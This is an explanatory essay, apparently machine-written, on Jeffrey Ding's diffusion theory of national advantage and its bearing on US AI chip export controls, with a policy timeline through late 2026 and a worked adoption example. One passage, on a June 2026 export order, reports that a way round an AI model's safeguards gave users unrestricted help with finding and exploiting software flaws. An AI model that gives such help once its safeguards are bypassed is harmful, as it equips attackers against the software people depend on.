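# What the diffusion theory of national advantage implies for AI chip controls and frontier strategy

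## What is the diffusion theory of national advantage?

The diffusion theory of national advantage is an account of how new technologies change the economic ranking of great powers. Its central claim is that when a technology can improve work across most of an economy, as electricity can, the country that spreads it most widely gains more from it than the country that invented it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed the theory in several articles and in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He drew it from the history of three industrial revolutions, and he applies it to the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence.

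Ding wrote against the leading-sector view, the standard explanation in his field, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. In the usual account of the First Industrial Revolution, Britain did this with cotton textiles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the view, that great powers have become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Politicians tend to think this way too. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping credited disruptive innovation with remaking the world, and the final report of America's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned that the United States would soon lose its technological lead to China unless it prepared for AI.

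### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it can keep improving, has uses in most industries, and works together with further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In an interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding contrasted these with the electric vehicle, which is important but has one use, transport. As a rough test, he suggested that the more enabling of two technologies is the general-purpose one. Advances in AI will change how companies design and build electric vehicles, but advances in electric vehicles do very little for AI.

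Technologies of this kind take a long time to produce large gains, and the electrification of factories shows why. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric dynamo but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, and they gained little. The large gains came only after they gave each machine its own electric motor and rearranged the factory around that. This took time because somebody had to work out the new layout, and engineers and managers in one industry after another had to learn it.

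General-purpose technologies are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. Drezner argues that if nobody can identify them beforehand, the theory explains the past but is of limited use for the present. His argument appears in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews published with Ding's reply (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Ding partly agrees. He told The New Bazaar that people should be humble about such forecasts, and the conversation turned to nanotechnology, which looked like the next great thing twenty-odd years ago. As signs that AI may be general-purpose, he points to the growing range of industries that use it and to patents. The patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of technical fields than those that cite biotechnology patents. A citation shows only that an inventor built on earlier work, so this is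 an early hint of AI's breadth and does not measure how much businesses use it.

### Two capacities and the gap between them

In his September 2023 testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished two abilities that people often confuse. Innovation capacity is a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread and adopt advances, wherever they were made. Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity is much weaker than its strong innovation capacity. Analysts who judge such a country only by its patents, research spending and scientific papers will overestimate how far it is likely to rise. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that a diffusion deficit led analysts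 to overestimate the Soviet Union in this way, and that China has the same weakness today.

How could a country be good at one and bad at the other? Inventing and adopting draw on partly different things. Openness to trade, institutions that encourage the transfer of technology, and a skilled workforce all affect how fast firms adopt, whoever made the discovery. Latecomers sometimes adopt faster than pioneers, a pattern that the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantages of backwardness. And even rich countries live largely on other people's ideas. Ding cites an estimate by the economist Jakob Madsen that 93 percent of the growth in total factor productivity in OECD countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. (Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.)

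Ding also claims that diffusion capacity is the better guide to a country's long-term growth. He relies on work by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, who found that signs that information about new products and processes was spreading, such as the number of books published about a technology, tracked later changes in productivity more closely than research spending and patenting did. The finding fits the theory, though books are evidence that people are learning about a technology rather than using it.

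### Where the two accounts disagree

One disagreement is about timing. On the leading-sector view, a country gains most early, while the new industry is growing fastest, so a country that is late has probably lost. Ding expects the effect on growth to take decades, because so many industries have to reorganise first. His paper for RAND, a research institute, applies this contrast to AI. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes a national security community preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence lasting a few years, but argues that the competition will be a "diffusion marathon". Drezner accepts that long lags are plausible and thinks they make the theory awkward for governments. If Ding is right, a change in the ranking of powers begins decades before anyone can see it, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

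The two accounts also differ on what gives a country its advantage. Leading-sector theorists think it comes from being first and then keeping rivals out. Ding thinks no country can do that with a technology as broad as electricity or AI. He expects several countries to have firms at the frontier and the basic advances to spread, so a country's advantage will depend on how thoroughly it uses technology that is available to all of them. He told the Senate that measures of diffusion capacity "can be better predictors" of long-term growth. He made a stronger claim in an interview with The Wire China, saying that diffusion capacity is "always" the most important factor for general-purpose technologies. The evidence he cites better supports what he told the Senate.

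In Ding's account, growth comes from improvements across many industries, including dull ones, whereas on the older view a leading sector can pull an economy along by itself. Ding thinks a few very successful exporters cannot make up for a backward service sector, so he is less impressed than many by China's success with electric vehicles. It reminds him of Japan in the 1980s, which led the world in consumer electronics while much of its service economy lagged.

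### From skills to power

Ding argues that skills lead to adoption, adoption to productivity, and productivity to power. The skills come from what he calls skill infrastructure: the schools, training, standards and professional bodies that prepare many people to apply a technology. In his book he writes that for widespread adoption "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". An engineering discipline turns the techniques of a few pioneers into standard practice that an average graduate can learn, so even a firm with no star scientists can use the technology. Firms may train too few people because workers can take general skills to a competitor, which gives governments a reason to pay for some of the training.

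With enough such people, firms in many industries can adopt the technology and rebuild their work around it, and productivity rises across the economy. A country that keeps this up for longer than its rivals pulls ahead. Ding judges whether a country is an economic great power by both size and efficiency, so neither a small rich state nor a large poor one qualifies. He relies on the historian Paul Kennedy for the final step, from a stronger economy to a stronger state. Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* ties the fortunes of great powers to their relative economic growth.

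Critics have questioned the skills link most closely. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, ask which institutions work and how one could know before seeing the results. If the only sign of a good skill infrastructure is that the technology spread, the theory risks being circular. Ding concedes that he does not specify the right institutional arrangement. He replies that it has changed from one revolution to the next, from mechanics' institutes with evening lectures to computer science degrees, while the institutions' function has stayed the same. That is a fair answer about the past, but it gives governments a goal without a way to reach it.

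Adopting AI may also require different skills, or fewer. Wei and Solingen raise the possibility that AI will replace workers so fast that its own replication drives its spread. Ding acknowledged to The New Bazaar that adoption could depend on creativity, or on communicating well with the systems, as much as on engineering. If so, the theory would need a starting point other than the supply of engineers, though its later steps could still hold.

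### The historical cases

Ding's evidence is mainly historical. He told ChinaTalk in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain outpaced France and the Netherlands in the First Industrial Revolution because iron machinery spread gradually through its whole economy, and that cotton textiles have received too much of the credit. France also produced many major breakthroughs, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics. In the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, the United States put machine tools to work in almost every branch of industry, although it did not build the most sophisticated machinery and sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates. By 1907, American manufacturing had more than twice as much installed horsepower per worker as British or German manufacturing. The Soviet Union, by contrast, launched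 the first satellite and came to lead the world in research spending relative to the size of its economy, but its planned enterprises had little reason to adopt what its laboratories produced, and it never built a broad economy on the new technologies.

The two theories differ most clearly on Japan. Japanese firms led several of the new industries in the 1980s, so the leading-sector view implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that it failed to do so because computers spread less widely there, especially in services. David Kang, another reviewer in Drezner and colleagues, offers simpler reasons: Japan had far fewer people, and its governments would not carry out the economic reforms it needed. Ding replies that Japan still came close. In the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent.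 These figures show that Japan was a real contender, but they don't answer Kang's point about reform, and slow computerisation could itself have been a symptom of an economy that resisted change.

Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample. Ding adds a statistical comparison of software engineering education and computerisation across a larger group of countries, which Wei and Solingen count in the theory's favour. This comparison tests whether skills lead to adoption, but the evidence that adoption leads to great-power status comes from the historical cases.

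### What Ding leaves out

Ding began his 2023 Senate testimony by explaining that his argument concerned a state's ability to exploit new technology and keep its economy growing faster than its rivals'. He said it had less bearing on military power, control over global supply chains, or prestige, where analysts may be right to put innovation first. Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, had drawn the same boundary that February before a congressional commission on relations with China. The theory therefore has little bearing on a purely military case for chip controls.

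According to the diffusion theory, a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe studied the military effects of electricity and concluded that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but late, and that they benefit armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base. Their argument is about slow transformation and does not cover a sudden advantage from a single breakthrough.

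Ding also conceded in his Senate testimony that innovation capacity and diffusion capacity often go together, and that the country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it widely. Much of the know-how behind a new technology is unwritten and stays with the people who developed it, which makes foreign inventions hard to absorb. So the theory's forecast is distinctive only for a country that is much stronger in one capacity than the other. Ding judges the United States to be strong in both, so we could not tell from American success with AI alone which capacity had produced it. He does not suggest giving up on frontier research. In *The Innovation Fallacy* he says that spending on laboratories and elite scientists helps adoption indirectly, and objects only that governments prescribe it for everything.

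The theory became contested in AI policy because Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips to protect an American lead at the frontier, while Ding argued that no country can monopolise a foundational technology and that the United States should prioritise adoption at home. Ding told The New Bazaar that the national security community's main reply is that AI differs from steam and electricity because AI systems may soon build better AI systems. On this view, the leading country could then gain a decisive advantage long before AI had slowly spread through the economy.

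## What have American chip controls tried to do, and where do they stand?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before they send the most capable AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences. It later extended the controls to factories that make chips for outside customers, rented computing in data centres abroad and, in June 2026, two American AI models. The government loosened its limits on selling fairly advanced chips to China in January 2026, but in November it made it harder for Chinese companies to rent them elsewhere.

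### How the controls work

A product may need a licence because of what it is, where it is going, who will receive it or how they will use it. For AI chips, the bureau relies mainly on total processing performance, which combines the number of calculations a chip makes per second with their precision. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies to which nobody may send American technology without a licence. The rules also cover Nvidia's most advanced chips, though they are made in Taiwan, because American technology is used to design and make them.

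An exporter applies to the bureau, which decides together with other departments. Under a "presumption of denial" standard, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case review" they start without a presumption either way. Changing the standard can therefore open or close a market even if the list of controlled products stays the same.

The official aims are partly military and partly about keeping a lead. The military aim appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. Officials feared that such models could be used for weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced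 Computing Commodities* (2026), from January of that year, was based on the need to maintain America's "technological superiority".

Ding's theory challenges the aim of a lasting lead but has little bearing on the military aim. Everyday commercial use is a harder case. The bureau exempted the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies from its November rule because it sees no comparable threat in them. But the same chips can train and run a model, and officials wrote the rule to cover both uses.

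### From chips to the factories that make them

The first rules came out on October 7, 2022. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts, they covered advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. They kept Chinese customers from legally buying Nvidia's H100, then its best AI chip. Nvidia sold them the H800 instead, a version that fell within the limits, until the bureau tightened those limits in October 2023. The company then designed the weaker H20 to comply with the new limits. A chip designer can see from a performance limit exactly what it may still sell, so the bureau has had to keep revising its limits.

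Controls on equipment are meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025) describes how the 2022 rules forced American toolmakers to withdraw the engineers who serviced China's advanced chip lines, while foreign competitors had to withdraw only engineers with American passports. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted spare parts and upgrades but still allowed their companies to service machines already in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work and outsiders would lose sight of what the factories were doing. Rhodium considered the continued servicing a serious gap. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could use older machines to make fairly advanced chips, and foreign servicing gave it time to improve.

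In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and added further controls on chipmaking equipment. AI processors need this memory, which consists of stacked chips that supply them with data very quickly, and Huawei's processors depended on imports of it from South Korea. The new controls barred exports to China of every generation then in production. But the press had reported the plan six months earlier, which Rhodium Group notes gave Huawei ample time to stockpile the memory. Under the same package, the United States claimed authority over chipmaking tools from any country if they contained even one American chip.

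Buyers could still get around the controls by ordering advanced chips from a foreign factory through another company. In January 2025 the bureau responded with a "foundry due diligence" rule. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* found that the rule affected more of the industry than companies had expected. If nobody can reliably vouch for a chip's performance, officials can refuse its export even when the chip isn't meant for AI.

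### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's last major step, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), rationed AI chips by country. "Diffusion" here means the export of chips and models and is unrelated to Ding's theory. The rule gave eighteen close allies in a top tier almost unrestricted access. China and other countries under American arms embargoes, in the bottom tier, could get practically nothing. All other countries, including several allies, could import chips up to a cap, with more allowed for companies that met American security conditions. The large American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power at home.

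Rhodium Group inferred that, besides denying chips to China, the framework aimed to keep the training of frontier models in the United States and a few trusted countries, and to make the rest of the world dependent on American infrastructure before China had enough chips to offer an alternative. It combined a frontier strategy with an export strategy, and the two conflicted because the caps limited how much American technology other countries could adopt.

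The framework also contained the first export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the control exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

In May 2025, before the framework's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. American companies and allied governments had objected to the framework. The administration promised a replacement but for a long time did not produce one. The announcement also left exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports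 that the Commerce Department left this loophole open for a year and that it is unclear how many chips were shipped through it.

The bureau closed it on May 31, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a requirement from November 2023 still applied to Chinese companies wherever they operated. But data centre operators acting in good faith could, until further notice, keep using and servicing chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

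### Selling the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips at the time but much more powerful than the H20. On January 15, 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its rules to match, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, similar chips from competitors such as AMD, and anything weaker.

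The exporter must show that the sale will not delay chips for American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Its total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

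Most of these conditions concern relative quantity. Officials had earlier tried to keep chips above a certain performance out of China altogether, but under this policy they accept such chips there as long as the United States has more of them and gets them first. People who think computing power decides the race at the frontier can disagree about whether that protects the American lead. The decision shows that the same government could pursue a lead either by denying China these chips or by limiting how many China has relative to the United States.

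Oddly, under the January rule, a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai could be considered on its merits, while an application for its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial.

Officials have reportedly approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to China. The number approved is a poor guide to the number delivered, because a licence only permits a sale and the Chinese government has reasons to discourage purchases. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow.

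### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

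The department used its power to tell a particular company, in an "is informed" letter, that particular exports need a licence. It does not publish these letters and normally uses them to stop dealings with specific buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to reports cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the department sent the letter because a way round the models' safeguards gave users unrestricted help with finding and exploiting software flaws.

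The government soon loosened the restriction. On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, which otherwise went only to approved American institutions. Anthropic restored international access to Fable on July 1 with tighter safeguards. In November the bureau formally removed the 2025 classification for model weights, along with most of the AI Diffusion Framework. The government still has the legal power it used for the June letters, so it could do the same again without writing a new rule. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that an executive order in June set up a standing process for officials to review frontier models before release.

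Though brief, this episode matters for a theory about adoption because businesses in allied countries had built the models into their daily work and lost them without warning. France's president said publicly that European governments could not build on systems that might be switched off overnight. An order of this kind can disrupt foreign companies' work the same day, much faster than a chip control, which limits what a country can build over the next few years.

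### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. The bureau advised in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, because the hardware stayed where it was and nothing was exported. It confirmed this in 2014. The Wiley law firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this history and concludes that the bureau has narrowed its old position considerably but not abandoned it.

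The bureau announced the new rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The rule controls the chips that make remote access possible, but still does not treat remote access itself as an export. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. An operator that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers on that scale. Operators that were already doing so before the rule have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

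"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The limit for the easier H200 reviews is 21,000 units per chip, so about 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold is far below a frontier training run. It would also cover a good deal of ordinary inference. Operators cannot avoid it just by spreading the work over several sites, because data centres networked to work as one count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

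The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. The bureau gave foundries fewer ways to show that a customer's chip is not restricted, and it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

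Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (Official texts now call AI "super intelligence," following an executive order.) Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without the usual advance notice and public comment. The department is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change the details.

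The rule's effect will depend largely on how officials use it. They will review applications case by case, so the same text could support a near-total ban or a trade that Washington supervises. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, President Trump steers Chinese demand towards the large American cloud companies. The position of older data centres is also uncertain, because Morrison Foerster calls several of the bureau's claims about the legal status of past projects that served Chinese customers contestable. Operators that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions", which is vague for a company deciding whether to drop its largest customer.

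The rule may already be having some effects. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of December 5. The firm also expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them on chips overseas. Rentals below the threshold still need no licence.

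### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

A licence requirement works only if officials find out where the chips go. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's largest customers. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Faisal 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*).

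On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them American technology now needs a licence, which officials will deny by default. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department did not say in its notice that any diversion had occurred. Before November, renting chips abroad to Chinese customers was generally lawful, so proof that Megaspeed did so would not by itself show that it broke the rules.

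The more serious allegation is against the Commerce Department itself. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau, and that the listing then stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it. The additions were the first to the Entity List in more than a year. If the reports are accurate, officials who already had the power to act caused the delay, and stricter rules would not have prevented it.

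Trade diplomacy had also held back enforcement. In September 2025 the bureau extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would have made it harder for those companies to carry on under another name. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) then suspended the change from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026. The restrictions on affiliates were due to return on that date unless the suspension was extended.

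### Early December 2026

White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on November 29 that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in China's state-run *Global Times*, also quotes Republican congressman Michael McCaul, who expects both parties to support chip legislation in the next Congress.

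Members of Congress have introduced several bills. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit authority over rented computing, which would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with many more Democrats.

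Rhodium Group thinks the administration could either trade access to American computing power for money and influence, or strictly enforce the November rule and withdraw the H200 licences. It thinks either policy would first require the government to stop smuggling and unregulated renting. Rhodium expects a policy somewhere between the two, because the president's advisers disagree and China could retaliate.

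## Does the theory imply that chip controls are a mistake?

Jeffrey Ding thinks American chip controls are misguided, but his theory does not show this on its own. If countries gain from AI mainly by using it widely, the United States has a good reason to promote its use at home. That leaves open whether it should also restrict China's supply of chips. Companies need chips to use AI as well as to develop it, so controls might slow adoption in China. In that case, the theory would give the United States a reason to keep them.

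### A sprint or a marathon

Ding's objection starts from his complaint, in a paper for RAND, that the United States is training for the wrong race. In an interview with the *South China Morning Post*, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he contrasted an "innovation sprint" to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) with a "diffusion marathon". Those who picture a sprint expect the winner to gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. The marathon has no obvious finish line, and Ding would judge progress by whether small businesses in Qinghai or Iowa can use what the leading laboratories have invented.

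Chip controls look much better in a short race than in a long one, because holding a rival back for two years could decide a three-year race but matters less in a forty-year one.

### The argument step by step

In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding deals with chip controls in only a few sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, and with the RAND paper's account of the race, his argument runs roughly as follows:

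1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. In past industrial revolutions, the country that adopted such a technology most widely gained more economic power than the country that invented it, and the gains took decades.
3. Competition over AI will follow the same pattern.
4. No country could monopolise the foundational innovations of those revolutions, so the United States cannot cut China off from AI.
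5. Chip controls are meant to stop frontier advances from reaching China, and they do little to change how widely either country adopts AI.
6. The effort that Washington puts into controls comes at the expense of adoption.
7. Therefore, the United States should give priority to adoption at home instead of to chip controls.

Premises 1 to 3 are the diffusion theory applied to AI, and they are enough to support promoting adoption. Ding needs premises 4 to 6 to argue against the controls. Each of these corresponds to a separate objection: that the controls cannot work, that they aim at the wrong target, and that they draw money and attention away from adoption. People who cite the theory often raise all three objections at once, but each objection needs different evidence.

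### "The controls cannot work"

This objection succeeds only if China can obtain or replace the restricted chips quickly enough that the controls make little difference. The theory makes the weaker prediction that knowledge of how to build and use a broad technology will eventually spread. Ding asked ChinaTalk how anyone could keep "such a foundational technology locked up", and contrasted it with pharmaceutical secrets. But the controls restrict a physical product that few companies can make, not the idea of AI. Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which argued for tighter controls, calls computing power "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models".

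Jordan Schneider and Matthew Mittelsteadt tried to close this gap in 2023 by discussing software and hardware separately. They argued, in an essay excerpted in ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, that the West could not rely on a lasting lead in either. Software spreads because researchers publish their methods and move between companies, spies steal models, and some developers give theirs away. Chinese companies could get hardware by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and Schneider thought China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. The best models that anyone can download are now Chinese, so the argument about software has held up well, but the one about hardware has done worse. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have about six times as much AI computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, even without tighter controls.

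The controls leak. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Leakage on that scale shows that Washington enforced its rules badly, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could enforce them, as Ding's word "unfeasible" implies.

### "They aim at the wrong target"

This is the objection closest to the theory, and it depends on two further assumptions. One is that the controls should serve long-term economic growth. Officials also have military aims, which Ding's theory largely leaves out. RAND (2026) describes competition over AI as five related races, including those to adopt AI across the economy, to develop artificial general intelligence, and to gain military power from AI. A policy that does nothing for adoption could still be worth having if it helps in one of the other races.

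The other assumption, that chip controls have little effect on adoption in China, is doubtful because a model uses computing power every time somebody gives it a task. According to Chris Miller's history of the controls, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, officials in 2022 were already coming to see advanced chips as necessary for deploying AI at scale as well as for developing it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on relatively few chips, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* argued that the controls would still limit how widely Chinese companies could deploy their models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) concluded that Washington should therefore restrict chips suited to running models, such as the H20.

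Ding told ChinaTalk that the United States could speed up AI adoption by giving more universities and small businesses access to computing power. By the same reasoning, a shortage of computing power should hinder adoption by small businesses in China.

How much it would hinder them is less clear. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when computing power is scarce, buyers with the most valuable uses outbid the rest. Factories would pay for AI agents before anyone paid for an AI psychologist. A country with half the chips it wants might therefore lose much less than half the economic benefit, although it would miss some uses that matter a great deal to people.

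### "They take money and attention from adoption"

The theory is of almost no help with this objection, which is about American budgets and politics. The objection holds only if Washington would do more for adoption without the controls. The best evidence Ding gives is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. He told The New Bazaar that the money for chip factories was much larger than the money for scientific and technical education, and arrived much faster. But that law subsidised factories, whereas export controls cost the government comparatively little. Ding also explains that education lost out because it benefits everybody a little, so no concentrated interest group lobbies for it. Removing the controls would not create such a group.

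An April 2024 New York Fed study, cited in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, found that the controls impose significant costs on American companies, but a CSIS study of thirty firms, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no harm to innovation. In any case, lost sales and lower research spending are different from slower adoption, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may go to American data centres instead.

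Supporters of the controls don't generally see a choice between controls and adoption either. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* calls the controls "just one half of a paired strategy", with investment at home and with allies as the other half. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* asks for bolder support for adoption while the government keeps expanding the supply of AI. Officials have limited time, so the objection that controls distract from adoption might still be right in practice. Showing this would require evidence of adoption measures that Washington neglected because it was busy with controls.

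### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the effect of controls on adoption. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe the United States or China.

Suppose that AI would raise a country's output by 20 percent if every firm used it, and that the gain is proportional to the share of firms that do. Country A invents the technology and starts adopting it in year 0, adding 3 percentage points of firms a year. Country B starts a year later but adds 5 points a year. After *t* years, 3*t* percent of firms in A use AI, against 5(*t* − 1) percent in B. B's adoption rate passes A's after 2.5 years, and its cumulative gains pass A's after about 4.4 years. By year 10, 30 percent of firms in A use AI, which raises its output by 6 percent, while 45 percent of firms in B use it, which raises its output by 9 percent. As Ding's theory predicts, the country that adopts AI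 faster gains more from it despite starting later.

If A imposes chip controls that slow adoption in B to 3 percentage points a year, only 27 percent of firms in B use AI in year 10, and B gains 5.4 percent, less than A. The two countries would gain the same amount if adoption in B grew by about 3.3 points a year, so the controls have to slow adoption in B by a third to make up for A's slower adoption.

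Suppose instead that the controls leave B with worse technology but do not slow its adoption. B again reaches 45 percent of firms by year 10. It falls to A's level only if full adoption is worth 13.3 percent to B instead of 20 percent. B's technology must therefore still be a third less valuable in year 10, because a gap that B has closed by then does not affect the comparison.

The two effects can also combine. If controls slow B's adoption by a fifth and make its technology a fifth less valuable, that is enough to put A ahead.

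| Case | Firms using AI in B, year 10 | Value of full adoption in B | B's gain | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 45% | 20% | 9% | 6% |
| B adopts more slowly | 27% | 20% | 5.4% | 6% |
| B has worse technology | 45% | 13.3% | 6% | 6% |
| Both, by a fifth | 36% | 16% | 5.8% | 6% |

The case against controls depends on how much they slow adoption and on how large and lasting a quality gap they create. The theory gives no estimate of either. A reader can accept Ding's account of steam and electricity and still favour the controls if she thinks they will keep enough chips out of Chinese offices and factories to slow adoption.

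In the last column of the table, A gains 6 percent in every case. The controls therefore never make A richer, and they are useful to A only if it cares about its position relative to B. A theory about the ranking of great powers assumes that countries care about this, but a government interested mainly in its citizens' living standards would look only at the last column and try to raise A's own 3 points a year.

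Neither country in the example stands for China. Ding thinks the United States is the better adopter as well as the leading inventor. If he is right, it can expect to win in the long run without controls. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees with him that the United States is running the wrong race, but argues that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to use. If that is right, the diffusion theory gives the United States a stronger reason to slow China's adoption, which is a problem for anyone who cites the theory against controls.

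### How large a gap in quality?

Most estimates put Chinese models months behind American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap in 2026 at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, although Washington tightened its controls over the same period. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

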